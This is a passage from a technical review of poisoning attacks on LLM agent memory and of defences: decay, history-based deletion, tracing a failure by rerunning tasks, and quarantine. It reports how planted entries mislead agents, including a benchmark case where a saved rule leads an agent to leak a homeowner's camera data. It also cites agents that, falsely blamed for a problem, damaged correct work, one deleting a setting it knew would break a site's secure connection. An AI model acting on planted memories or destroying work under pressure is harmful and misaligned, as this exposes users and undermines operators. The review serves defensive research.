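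The protection weakened when the agent retrieved more entries. The attacker also sent four requests instead of two in these tests, but that change alone had made no significant difference.

| Entries retrieved | Injection success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 13.33% |
| 10 | 100% | 38% | 27.27% |

If the memory saved all four planted requests alongside the six legitimate entries, an agent that retrieves ten entries would see the whole store, and the legitimate entries could no longer keep the planted ones out of its context. Attack success with GPT-4o-mini was still only 38%, compared with 62% for a store that started empty, so correct examples seem to help even when false ones are in the same context.

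Singh's simulation shows a similar effect when a majority vote decides between memory entries. Four honest entries outvoted one or three false ones every time, but ten false entries always won.

Honest entries also helped in MemoryDojo and in Dong and colleagues' tests, though on some of Dong and colleagues' datasets most attacks still succeeded.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect attacks to be much harder in a real hospital, where the store could contain millions of records. That may be too optimistic, because the total number of records matters less than how many closely match the question. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks may have dozens of relevant entries, but a new patient may have none.

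### When decay may help an attacker

If honest entries protect the agent, a defence that removes them could make attacks easier. This is an inference, since the researchers did not run their attack experiments with decay switched on. Suppose staff last asked about patient 114 a month ago and the resulting entries scored 0.8. With a half-life of 30 days and a cut-off of 0.5, the agent stopped using them after about 20 days. An entry planted now would compete with no honest entries about this patient, so for questions about patient 114 the agent is close to the empty-store condition, in which attacks succeeded most often.

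This problem can arise even without a cut-off. Singh's memory system stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, and without new evidence these probabilities drift back towards being equal. Suppose there are two possible files for patient 114, and four honest entries, each 80% reliable, support the right one. The odds in its favour are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 to 1, which is a probability of 99.6%. A false entry with the same reliability would lower this only to 98.5%.

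Now suppose that the belief drifts halfway back to 50% before the false entry arrives. The probability of the right file has fallen to about 75%, and the false entry lowers it to 43%, so the agent prefers the wrong file. Before the decay, it would have taken five false entries to change the agent's belief. Singh's tests never triggered this form of decay, so this example is calculated from the formulas, not measured.

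In this example, the system trusts the false entry as much as the honest ones. Singh's proposed defence prevents that by limiting trust according to the channel an entry came through, whatever its wording. In the simulation, four trusted entries withstood 50 false ones from a channel with low trust. The protection failed when the false content passed through a trusted tool, unless the system also tracked where the tool got it.

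*Forget to Improve* (2026) also found that forgetting gives little protection without a good measure of trust. Its agent has limited memory and forgets the least useful entries. When it judged entries by usefulness alone, the injection success rate stayed near 0.8, no better than when it kept everything, because poisoned entries could look useful. When it also considered each entry's origin, the rate fell to zero because every poisoned entry scored below the system's trust threshold.

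Decay is more likely to help when people keep saving correct entries on the same subject. If hospital staff record a patient's current ward every day, an old false entry loses trust while new correct ones replace it. But staff may record a drug allergy only once, so a correct entry would lose trust with no newer one to replace it. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes fixed age-based rules as predictable and easy to debug but "blind to context", and gives a missed allergy record as an example of a potentially fatal memory failure.

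A hospital could exempt such records from decay, as OpenClaw does with its undated notes, but it would then need another way to find false entries among them. It could also use decay only to rank records and drop the cut-off, so that an old allergy record would still reach the model when nothing newer matched the request. Other kinds of filter can also withhold honest entries. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested a simple filter that asked a model whether to trust each retrieved memory. The filter withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, although none of the memories was malicious.

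## Removing memories that precede failures: a study of three agents

Time decay treats true and false entries of the same age alike. The system can use the results of later tasks to distinguish them. If tasks keep failing when the agent uses an entry, the system can delete that entry without anyone working out what is wrong with it.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on three agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from the first version of the study, released in 2025. The study is about reliability, and the errors in memory were the agents' own rather than an attacker's, so any conclusion about poisoning is an inference.

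### How one stored error leads to others

The agents do very different work:

- EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing code. It retrieves four entries per task.
- AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next three seconds. It retrieves one entry.
- CIC-IoT Agent looks at network traffic from smart devices and names the type of cyberattack, if any. It retrieves three entries.

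Each memory entry holds a past task and the agent's output, which the agent uses as a worked example. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the new output usually resembled the stored output too. They call this "experience-following". It makes memory useful when the stored output is right, but if that output is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error and may save it again.

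To measure the damage, the researchers compared AgentDriver with a version that retrieved the same examples, but with the correct path in each. When AgentDriver saved everything, or used a weak check on what to save, it fell further and further behind this version. With a strict check it caught up, and after roughly 2,000 tasks it was slightly ahead. In another test, the researchers added random errors to AgentDriver's starting entries and stopped it from saving new ones. Its performance still dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

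In *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of slides for a Japanese study group, Ida (2026) gives figures from the published version. EHRAgent answered 16.75% of questions correctly with a fixed memory of correct examples, 13.05% when it added every output to its memory, and 38.50% when it added only outputs that matched the known answers.

### Deleting for poor results and deleting for low use

Some bad entries get past any check, so the researchers also tested ways to remove them later. After each task, an evaluator scores the result, and every entry that the agent retrieved for the task receives that score. History-based deletion removes an entry if

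number of retrievals > n, and average score ≤ β.

Requiring at least n retrievals keeps the system from judging an entry on one or two unlucky tasks. Xiong and colleagues call the scores "free quality labels" because the agent has to do the tasks anyway. However, the labels take no extra work only if the results are already being evaluated.

The alternative is to delete any entry that the agent retrieved α times or fewer during a recent period. EHRAgent's store deleted entries that were not retrieved in 200 tasks, and the other two agents' stores deleted those retrieved at most once in 300. This rule resembles GitHub Copilot's 28-day rule but measures the period in tasks. Both rules keep a false entry if the agent retrieves it often.

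The researchers also combined the rules. Their printed formula multiplies the two conditions, so the system would delete only entries that meet both. This should delete fewer entries than either rule alone, yet the combined rule left the smallest store in every comparison. With strict evaluation, for example, EHRAgent ended with 248 entries, compared with 302 under low-use deletion and 784 under history-based deletion. In the experiments, the system therefore almost certainly deleted entries that met either condition, which is also how Ida describes the rule.

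### Results with strict and coarse evaluators

The strict evaluator compared each output with the known answer, as a stand-in for careful human checking. For AgentDriver, it measured the distance between the planned path and the reference path. The coarse evaluator was automatic. For EHRAgent, it was the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. For the other agents, a language model judged whether the output looked right. The same evaluator determined what the agent saved and supplied the scores for history-based deletion.

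The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of entries in brackets.

| Evaluator and deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no deletion | 38.89 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |
| Strict, low use | 39.04 (302) | 50.94 (467) | 61.83 (148) |
| Strict, history-based | 42.65 (784) | 51.81 (846) | 67.67 (755) |
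| Strict, combined | 42.88 (248) | 49.81 (323) | 63.50 (82) |
| Coarse, no deletion | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.04 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
| Coarse, low use | 30.30 (379) | 36.39 (426) | 59.58 (163) |
| Coarse, history-based | 32.04 (1,818) | 34.02 (1,019) | 53.08 (1,115) |
| Coarse, combined | 29.52 (377) | 35.63 (372) | 53.83 (160) |

With strict evaluation, history-based deletion improved all three agents, though AgentDriver's gain was only about 17 of 2,000 tasks and could be due to chance. With coarse evaluation, EHRAgent gained less than a point, AgentDriver lost three points and CIC-IoT Agent lost almost eight. CIC-IoT Agent's store ended up slightly larger than without deletion, possibly because the evaluator approved more new outputs, including wrong ones, than the rule removed.

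Low-use deletion cut the stores by 60% to 85% and never lowered scores by more than 1.5 points. Huang found a much larger loss from discarding old facts, but each of Huang's questions depended on one specific fact. The three agents in this study had many similar examples, so another could usually replace a deleted one. The published version is less favourable to low-use deletion. In Ida's figures for strict evaluation, it lowered CIC-IoT Agent's score by 4.6 points.

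The gains from history-based deletion held up better. In the published version, EHRAgent's score rose from 38.67% to 42.06%, AgentDriver's from 51.00% to 51.81% and CIC-IoT Agent's from 85.40% to 89.60%. The score of a fourth agent, which predicted numbers in an artificial task, fell from 70.95% to 69.80%.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of examples that looked relevant but didn't help, so it may have little to do with false entries. For similar tasks, the agent's output resembled the deleted examples much less than it resembled the ones that remained. By contrast, an agent follows a successful poisoned entry closely. The rule could still delete such an entry if the evaluator marked the resulting tasks as failures, but they did not test this.

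### What a weak evaluator does to the scores

Suppose the evaluator approves a share a of correct outputs and a share b of wrong ones. An entry whose tasks really succeed at rate s then has an expected score of

a × s + b × (1 − s).

The difference between a good entry's score and a bad one's is multiplied by a − b. With a perfect evaluator, entries with success rates of 70% and 30% are 40 points apart. If the evaluator approves 80% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, their scores are 68% and 52%, only 16 points apart. With β at 0.5, the bad entry is then more likely than not to have a passing average over many uses.

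If an evaluator approves every output that looks finished, a and b are equal and its scores contain no information about quality. EHRAgent's coarse evaluator may come close to this, because an agent that copied a wrong answer can finish the task as confidently as one that found the right answer.

Better automatic evaluators are possible. The published version compared several for deciding what to save. According to Ida, EHRAgent reached 26.19% with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator and 34.66% with a GPT-4.1-mini model trained on 300 labelled examples, not far below the 38.50% with strict evaluation. Ida questions whether 300 examples per task are cheap to produce, especially where a correct answer is hard to define.

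In the hospital example, if nobody notices the wrong prescriptions, the evaluator may record a success, and the note about file 141 gets a better average each time it misleads the agent.

### How often the rule deletes an honest entry

Even a perfect evaluator leaves room for bad luck. Take n = 5 and β = 0.5, and an honest entry whose tasks succeed 70% of the time, independently of one another. The rule first tests the entry after six uses and deletes it if three or fewer of the tasks succeeded. The chance of that is

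1 − (15 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 + 0.7⁶) ≈ 0.256, or about 26%.

The rule tests the entry again after every later use. If the agent uses the entry indefinitely, the total chance of deletion rises to about 33%, so most of the risk comes from the first test. The table extends the calculation to other success rates and to a threshold of 0.7, which EHRAgent used with the strict evaluator.

| Success rate of tasks that use the entry | Deleted at first test, β = 0.5 | Ever deleted, β = 0.5 | Deleted at first test, β = 0.7 |
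|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| 80% | 10% | 12% | 34% |
| 70% | 26% | 33% | 58% |
| 50% | 66% | 100% | 89% |
| 30% | 93% | 100% | 99% |

The rule's details matter when an entry has been used so few times. Xiong and colleagues use "more than n" in their formula but "at least n" in their description. Under "at least n", the first test comes after five uses instead of six, and the honest entry's chance of deletion falls from 26% to 16% because an odd number of tasks can't split evenly. Waiting for 20 uses would cut that chance to about 5%, but would also give every bad entry at least 20 chances to do harm.

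The threshold also has to suit the difficulty of the tasks. EHRAgent answered only about 43% of questions correctly, so an entry with that success rate would have a 94% chance of failing its first test at β = 0.7. Accuracy still rose, probably because similar examples remained in memory. If a fact recorded only once, such as a drug allergy, were removed, no similar entry would remain to replace it.

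If the system quarantined entries instead of deleting them, it would need a way to retest them, because an unused entry gets no new scores and its average can't recover.

### Bad entries that the rule misses

An entry may be retrieved for many tasks and cause harm in only a few. The note about file 141 is similar to requests about other patients' charts, so the agent may retrieve it for those as well, with no ill effect. If an entry ruins a share h of the tasks that use it and the rest succeed at rate s, its average approaches

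(1 − h) × s.

With s at 90% and β at 0.5, an entry's long-run average falls to the threshold only if the entry ruins at least 44% of its tasks. An entry that ruins one task in 20 averages about 86% and has a 4% chance of deletion at its first test. The honest entry with a 70% success rate has caused no harm but is about six times as likely to be deleted. The rule measures how often tasks fail, not how serious the failures are, and in a hospital one wrong prescription can outweigh many correct answers.

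Entries that the agent seldom uses may never be tested. If the agent uses the note only when staff ask about patient 114, and they ask twice a year, the sixth use is about three years away. Low-use deletion would remove the note sooner, so the two rules complement each other. Both rules can still miss an entry that the agent uses regularly and that rarely does harm.

A long good record can also protect an entry that has become false. Suppose a note about a chart's location has an 80% success rate over 100 uses, and then the hospital moves the chart. Even if every later task fails, the average takes 60 failures to fall to 50%. A moving average in which each new result counts for a tenth of the score would fall below 50% after five failures. The defence DREAM, described in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), uses this kind of moving average, though its aim is to avoid overreacting to single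 tasks.

### Entries retrieved together share the blame

EHRAgent retrieves four entries at a time, and all four receive the same score. If one is false and the task fails, the other three also get a low score. Suppose a correct entry is retrieved with the false one in three of its first six uses, and all three tasks fail. Its average is at most 50%, so the rule deletes it even if the other three tasks succeed. The rule may delete the false entry too, but the system loses correct records that help protect the agent against later false ones. AgentDriver avoids this problem by retrieving only one entry per task.

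Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, analysed a similar score called Memory Worth. The system counts each entry's successes and failures and divides the successes by the total. The counts also show how much evidence supports the score, since 80 successes in 100 uses is much stronger evidence than eight in ten. Entries with too few uses count as uncertain and should not be removed because of their score.

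Simsek proves that, under certain assumptions, the score converges to the probability that a task succeeds given that the agent retrieved the entry. The score therefore measures association, not cause. A useful entry that the agent retrieves mainly for hard tasks will score poorly, and a useless one that usually appears beside a good entry will score highly.

After 10,000 tasks in a simulation with 100 memories, the scores closely matched the memories' true usefulness, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). Conditions were ideal, as the simulated agent retrieved eight random memories at a time, so each was used about 800 times. When task difficulty affected the results, the correlation fell to about −0.33, so better memories tended to have worse scores. Looking only at hard tasks raised it to about 0.14, which is still weak. Simsek also found that separating memories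 that usually appear together required about 30% "retrieval diversity", meaning that the agent must sometimes retrieve one without the other.

Most uses of an entry may provide no evidence of its quality. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) measured the effect of 60 memories on later tasks and found no difference in 84.8% of 1,157 memory-task pairs. *MemCredit* (2026) removed one memory at a time from a web agent's context and found no effect on its decisions in about 87% of cases. How relevant a memory seemed was also almost unrelated to how much it helped. If these figures are typical, an entry affects only about one in seven of the tasks it is scored on, so six uses may include only one that provides evidence of its quality.

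Removing entries one at a time scores them more fairly, but EHRAgent would need up to four extra runs per task. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* instead estimates how much each retrieved memory contributed and divides the task's score accordingly. A system could also do the extra runs only after serious failures and trace each failure to its source, which is the problem MemSecBench studies.

### TraceRetain: adding failed attempts to memory

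*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) describes TraceRetain, a system that gives each memory entry a weighted score. The score depends on whether the stored attempt succeeded, whether the entry helped later tasks, its age, how often the agent uses it, and how specific or repetitive it is. When the store is full, TraceRetain removes the entry with the lowest score first. One version uses weights set by hand, and the other uses weights tuned on 20 tasks.

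Reddy tested TraceRetain with GPT-5-mini in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household jobs such as putting a clean apple in the fridge. In ordinary runs, memory helped, but it made little difference which entries the system kept. Reddy then added three failed attempts at the same task after every real entry, so 75% of saved entries were noise. The table shows the results over 100 tasks. A retrieved entry counts as relevant if it records a success at the same or a closely related job.

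| Rule for keeping entries | Final entries, with noise | Tasks solved, with noise | Relevant retrievals, without noise | Relevant retrievals, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 88 | – | – |
| Keep everything | 400 | 95 | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| Keep the newest 50 | 50 | 94 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| TraceRetain, fixed weights | 50 | 96 | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| TraceRetain, tuned weights | 50 | 97 | 16.9% | 16.6% |

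Deletion by age did worst because the newest 50 entries covered only about 12 real tasks, and the rest were noise. The unlimited store kept the good entries, but the failed ones had the same task descriptions and embeddings, so the search could not tell them apart. A close match to the request therefore did not indicate a good entry. The unlimited store had the highest average similarity between requests and retrieved entries, at 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the tuned version of TraceRetain.

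The differences in tasks solved are too small to rank the methods. Reddy ran the noisy test only once, the confidence intervals overlap, and TraceRetain's scoring was built to detect the kind of noise that was added. A higher share of relevant retrievals also doesn't guarantee better results. On 50 new tasks after a run without added noise, the agent solved 47 with the unlimited store, which had the highest share of relevant retrievals (45.2%), and 49 with the tuned version of TraceRetain, which had 29.2%.

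The test is also limited as evidence about poisoning because its bad entries were labelled as failures. A poisoned entry may look like a success, as the record of the nurse's completed request does. TraceRetain would then have to rely on the results of later tasks, with the same problems of weak evaluation and shared blame.

### When a model turns failures into false rules

A deletion rule reduces each failure to a number. A language model could instead read about the failures and decide which entries to remove, but it might also write new entries. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which this went wrong.

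Their agent, based on GPT-5.4, solved puzzles in which it had to work out how one coloured grid becomes another. It kept a short list of strategies, which it revised as it went. In one run of 200 puzzles, the researchers showed the model its successes and its failed attempts, along with the wrong outputs those attempts produced. They expected it to remove bad strategies, but it instead found patterns in the failed code and wrote them up as new strategies.

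Two of the five strategies left at the end described the same rule for shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, but none of the six puzzle types in the run involved anything like it. The researchers traced the rule to a code fragment that kept appearing in failed programs and erased the leftmost cell of a row. The model apparently treated this repeated mistake as a deliberate technique and added detailed instructions for applying it.

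This documented run shows that a memory system can create false entries when it draws lessons from failures, even with no attacker involved. A single run doesn't show how often this happens. Keeping these lessons apart from ordinary memories, as the defence A-MemGuard does, would at least make them easier to find and remove.

Deletion itself seems to help. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied what the model could do to its list of strategies. Accuracy was 43.2% when it could rewrite existing ones, 50.0% when it could only add new ones, and 64.0% when it could add and delete but not rewrite. Keeping the original solutions without summarising them gave 76.6%. In an online shopping test, the agent's success rate rose after the removal of a single faulty procedure, which had led it to keep clicking to the next page of products instead of buying one.

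## Tracing a failure to its source and repairing the store: MemSecBench

Instead of averaging results over many tasks, a system can use quarantine to investigate a single failure. The procedure has six steps:

1. Observe a failure, such as the nurse's report that the prescriptions belong to someone else.
2. List the entries that the model had in its context during the task.
3. Find out which of them led to the failure.
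4. Withhold that entry from retrieval without deleting it.
5. Run the task again, along with other tasks that use the entry.
6. Restore the entry if it is sound, or correct or delete it if it isn't.

The second step needs a log of what the agent retrieved. The third is the hardest.

### Rerunning the task without each entry

Suppose the nurse's request retrieved three entries: the false note that patient 114's chart is in file 141, a note that the patient has moved to ward 6, and a note that staff want the newest prescriptions first. The system reruns the request three times, leaving out a different entry each time. Without the false note, the agent looks the patient up in the hospital's index and opens the right file. It still opens file 141 when either of the other notes is left out, so the false note caused the failure.

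Suppose the ward note were instead a record of an earlier request that also gave file 141 as the source of patient 114's prescriptions. If the system removed only one of the two false entries, the other would still mislead the agent.

| Left out of the rerun | One false entry | Two false entries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wrong file | Wrong file |
| The note about file 141 | Right file | Wrong file |
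| The second entry (ward note or earlier request) | Wrong file | Wrong file |
| The note about the order of prescriptions | Wrong file | Wrong file |
| The first two entries together | Right file | Right file |

Removing entries in pairs solves this case, but ten retrieved entries form 45 pairs and 1,023 possible groups of all sizes. Running the task with one entry at a time takes only ten runs. Each false entry would then cause a failure by itself, but this test misses errors that arise only when the agent combines two entries.

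Similar methods exist for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, which retrieves the top documents for a wrong answer, identifies the ones responsible, and repeats the search until no poisoned ones remain among the top results. Repeating the search catches copies that move up when others are removed. RAGOrigin, from *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), narrows the collection to candidate documents, scores each for responsibility, and adapts its cut-off to the scores. RAGCharacter, from *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), hides parts of the retrieved text and reruns the question to find the exact passage at fault, which is useful when a document is mostly true.

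### MemAudit: removal plus a search for contradictions

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, applied the removal test to agent memory. For each failure, an entry's influence is

harm in the original run − harm in the rerun without the entry,

where harm is 1 if the agent does what the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. With one false entry in the hospital example, the note scores 1 and the others 0. With two, every entry scores 0.

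MemAudit therefore adds a second score, for contradiction. It uses a small language model to check whether each entry contradicts others on similar subjects, and gives more weight to contradictions between closely related entries. The final score is 60% influence and 40% contradiction. MemAudit analyses all the failures before removing anything, so an early deletion can't distort a later test.

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against MINJA with three models. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the models.

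| Method | Question answering | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 50–70% | 80–83% |
| Random removal of as many entries | 49–74% | 78–87% |
| Influence only | 28–34% | 46–48% |
| Contradictions only | 32–49% | 45–50% |
| Both | 0–10% | 0% |

Combining the two scores worked far better than using either alone, but only with the right weighting. The three other weightings tested left attack success between 19% and 43%, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which weighting was best. Tan and colleagues also did not report how many legitimate entries MemAudit removed.

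MemAudit stopped working when poisoned entries made up about a quarter of the store. After the repair, attacks still succeeded 40% to 87% of the time, because the poisoned entries supported one another and no longer stood out. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring the whole store to an earlier state in such cases.

### Why one rerun is not enough

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so a failed task may succeed on a rerun by luck. In *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the questions that MemPro, a system that revises its own memory program, had failed. With nothing changed, MemPro answered 31% of them correctly on one benchmark.

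If every failed task had a 31% chance of succeeding on any rerun, testing three harmless entries by rerunning the task once without each would wrongly implicate at least one of them 67% of the time (1 − 0.69³). Requiring three successes in three reruns for each entry lowers this to about 9%. Some failures are even less stable, since about half of the failed tasks that succeeded on a second run failed again on a third. The system should therefore also rerun the task with all the entries in place, as a comparison.

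Some failures are not caused by any memory entry. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judging model traced 52% of the failures to a memory item that the agent had followed and found no link to memory in the rest.

### How often a model can find the mistake

A developer can also give the log to a language model and ask where things went wrong, instead of rerunning the task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, Who&When, with 184 annotated failures from multi-agent systems. It defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have made the task succeed, and counts the earliest if there are several. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the exact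 step. People found the work hard too. Three experts spent 84 hours on the annotations, almost half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

Newer results on Who&When are much better. *FALAT* (2026), published in June, found the step that caused the failure in 46.0% of the short logs from automatically generated systems and 29.1% of the longer logs from a hand-built one. In October, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models by asking them directly for the step. GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 52.4% of short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of long ones. The study's percentages for long logs imply a sample of only 28, so 39.3% is 11 correct answers.

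Results also vary between benchmarks. The *ReCast* method (2026) ranked the right step first in 84.05% of cases on one benchmark, but in only 35.69% and 27.04% on the two parts of another, TraceElephant. On the first part, the right step was among its top five 78% of the time. A model may therefore be more useful for shortlisting suspects, which the system can then test by removing them.

Memory errors may be among the harder ones to find, because agents often retrieve entries at the start of a task and early errors can be harder to detect. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, reports that in one multi-agent system the judging model found 8% of early errors, 19% of middle ones and 52% of late ones, but that accuracy was roughly even across the run in two other systems. The log of the failed task also doesn't record how a false entry got into the store weeks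 earlier.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording a failure as unresolved when the evidence fits several causes, and leaving the final decision about the cause to a person. In a memory store, an unresolved failure could justify temporarily quarantining an entry but not deleting it.

### MemSecBench: from storage to harm to repair

*MemSecBench*, published in July 2026, measures what happens when an agent tries to repair its own store. It runs 310 cases from office work, daily life, and code and science on each of 24 combinations of two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5) and four memory systems. The memory systems are the agent's own memory files, Mem0, a version of Mem0 that links entries mentioning the same names, and A-MEM.

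Each case starts with a store of honest memories and has three stages. In the first, the agent encounters harmful content during a task and may save it. If it does, the benchmark makes two copies of the poisoned store. In the second stage, a user makes an ordinary request on a related subject to the agent using one copy. In the third, the agent runs a security check on the other copy.

In one smart-home case, the agent saves a rule that it should share device details and camera information with an after-sales group without asking again. Later, the homeowner asks for a maintenance summary. In the four combinations the study describes in detail, the agent retrieved the rule and sent the information to a simulated outside service. The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the outside service's records show the harm, so a stated plan or an unsent draft doesn't count.

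On average, the harmful content was in the store after the first stage in 84.2% of cases. The agent later retrieved it in 76.1%, acted under its influence in 53.7% and carried the attack through to the harmful result in 50.3%. The largest drop came between retrieval and use, so the models stopped more attacks than the memory systems did.

The overall rate of 50.3% is far above the roughly 5% that OpenClaw had in MPBench. One likely reason is that tasks in MemSecBench can explicitly ask the agent to save the harmful content, as the study's sample case does. The rate therefore measures the risk once such content has reached the agent, and we can infer little from it about how often attackers get that far.

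In the repair stage, every case uses the same neutral instruction, which requires the agent to compare its memory with trusted files, delete or correct only what it confirms is unsafe, and search again to check the result. The instruction does not identify the bad entry. A judging model then compares the store before and after the repair. A repair succeeds if the harmful meaning is gone and every required honest memory survives, even if reworded. Marking a rule as invalid counts as removing its meaning, but lowering its rank does not. The table shows the average outcomes for stores that contained the harmful content.

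| | All honest memories kept | At least one honest memory lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful meaning gone | 56.1% | 30.2% | 86.3% |
| Harmful meaning still there | 6.4% | 7.3% | 13.7% |
| Total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

Agents removed the harmful meaning in 86% of cases, but in more than a third of those they also lost legitimate content, so a test that checked only for removal would have overstated their success.

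The next table gives averages over the three models.

| Memory system | Attack success, OpenClaw | Attack success, Hermes | Successful repair, OpenClaw | Successful repair, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own files | 52% | 53% | 68% | 45% |
| Mem0 | 44% | 57% | 62% | 51% |
| Mem0 with linked names | 43% | 55% | 60% | 41% |
| A-MEM | 50% | 48% | 90% | 31% |

A-MEM had the best repair rate with OpenClaw and the worst with Hermes, so a memory system's repair rate with one agent does not reliably predict its rate with another. Rates for individual combinations of agent, memory system and model ranged from 21.2% (Hermes, A-MEM and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) to 93.3% (OpenClaw, A-MEM and GPT-5.5). Small differences are unreliable because each combination ran each case only once and the judging model disagreed with human annotators on about 9% of a sample.

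MemSecBench doesn't test the full quarantine procedure, because its security check doesn't start from an observed failure. A report like the nurse's would give the agent a better idea of where to look. But the benchmark's agents could compare their memory with trusted files, which a real system may lack.

Repairing a store may delete honest content that shares an entry with something harmful. *memorywire* (2026) tested seven ways to clean a store containing 30 bad entries of five kinds. The best method, deleting everything from untrusted sources, removed four of the five kinds and scored 0.64 on a scale where doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. The fifth kind was a harmful instruction inside an otherwise honest entry from a trusted source. No automatic method could remove it without also destroying the honest fact, so memorywire's recovery tool quarantines such entries for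 a person to review.

### Why removing one entry leaves its descendants

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an error can persist after the entry that introduced it is deleted, which they call error reproduction. An agent follows a bad rule and saves a record of what it did. Later it summarises its records and writes a new rule containing the same error. In the hospital, an agent that summarises its records about patient 114 could write the false note again after staff have deleted it, because the record of the nurse's request still contains the error.

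Their analysis divides the risk at each summarising step into three probabilities:

- q, the chance that the summary draws on a record made with a bad rule in the agent's context;
- α, the chance that the new rule is then bad as well;
- η, the chance that the system saves this bad rule.

The probability that the step adds a bad descendant to the store is q × α × η. With illustrative values of 30%, 50% and 80%, this is 12%. Deleting the original rule doesn't change the old records, so the risk can continue. Withholding every record made under the rule's influence reduces q to zero, and checking new rules before saving them lowers η.

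Direct evidence that errors reproduce is limited. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. However, difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many rules were in each group.

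A second experiment compared agents that stored their rules with agents that wrote new guidance for each task and then discarded it. Both kept records of past tasks. Discarding the guidance raised success in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 points. This suggests stored rules do harm when agents reuse them, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of direct reuse from that of reproduction.

### What quarantine preserves

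To find an entry's descendants, the system needs to know which tasks used it and what the agent saved afterwards. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends quarantining an entry and recording its links to other entries before deleting anything. Even a careful repair covers only the descendants someone has found, so the repair report should state which descendants the system checked, which places it couldn't inspect and what traces remain.

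*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example of a memory entry that records the user's request, the planning step and the tool call that led to it, and has fields for quarantine and expiry. If staff discover that a session was compromised, the system can withhold everything saved during that session.

The original evidence also helps to decide whether an entry was wrong. Lee and colleagues gave an agent short lessons from past tasks, with or without access to the full record behind each lesson. On tasks the agent could solve without memory, wrong or misapplied lessons caused 26 failures when it had only the lessons and 13 when it also had access to the records. If a system deletes the records along with a suspect lesson, nobody can check the lesson against them.

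Repairing the store doesn't undo what the agent has already done. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that few memory systems can reverse decisions based on a bad entry, and fewer still can reverse outside effects such as payments. If a doctor has already acted on the wrong prescriptions, the hospital needs the quarantined entry and its history to find the other patients affected.

A drawback of quarantine is that a legitimate entry is unavailable during the review. If that entry is a drug allergy record, the agent should at least tell the doctor that it is withholding something relevant.

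### How someone could get honest entries withdrawn

If a reported failure is enough to quarantine an entry, anyone who can report or cause failures can remove legitimate information. A user could complain about correct answers, or repeatedly give the agent tasks that it can't complete. The system would then quarantine whatever legitimate entries it had retrieved, which would also make the agent more vulnerable to poisoning.

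The removal test doesn't prevent this by itself, because it shows that an entry changed the answer but not which answer was right. The honest entries that affect answers most are therefore the easiest to implicate with a false complaint. Suppose someone falsely claims that the agent was wrong not to recommend penicillin. A rerun without the patient's allergy record produces the recommendation, so the record looks like the cause of a failure.

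None of the studies above tested this kind of abuse. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tested agents by falsely blaming them for problems after they had completed a task correctly or taken over correct work. The agents had evidence supporting the work but couldn't access the facts that would have settled the matter. The worst of the 14 models damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs. In one case, an agent recognised that deleting a certificate setting would disable a website's secure connection, and deleted it anyway. The agents damaged files and services rather than quarantined memories, but an agent that investigates complaints about its own memory would face the same pressure.

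A control that acted on warning signs during the run reduced the harm by 74%. A comparable control for a memory store would confirm the failure from an independent source before withholding any entry. In the penicillin example, a pharmacist could check the patient's medical record while the allergy entry stayed in use.

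## Comparing memories and recording lessons: A-MemGuard

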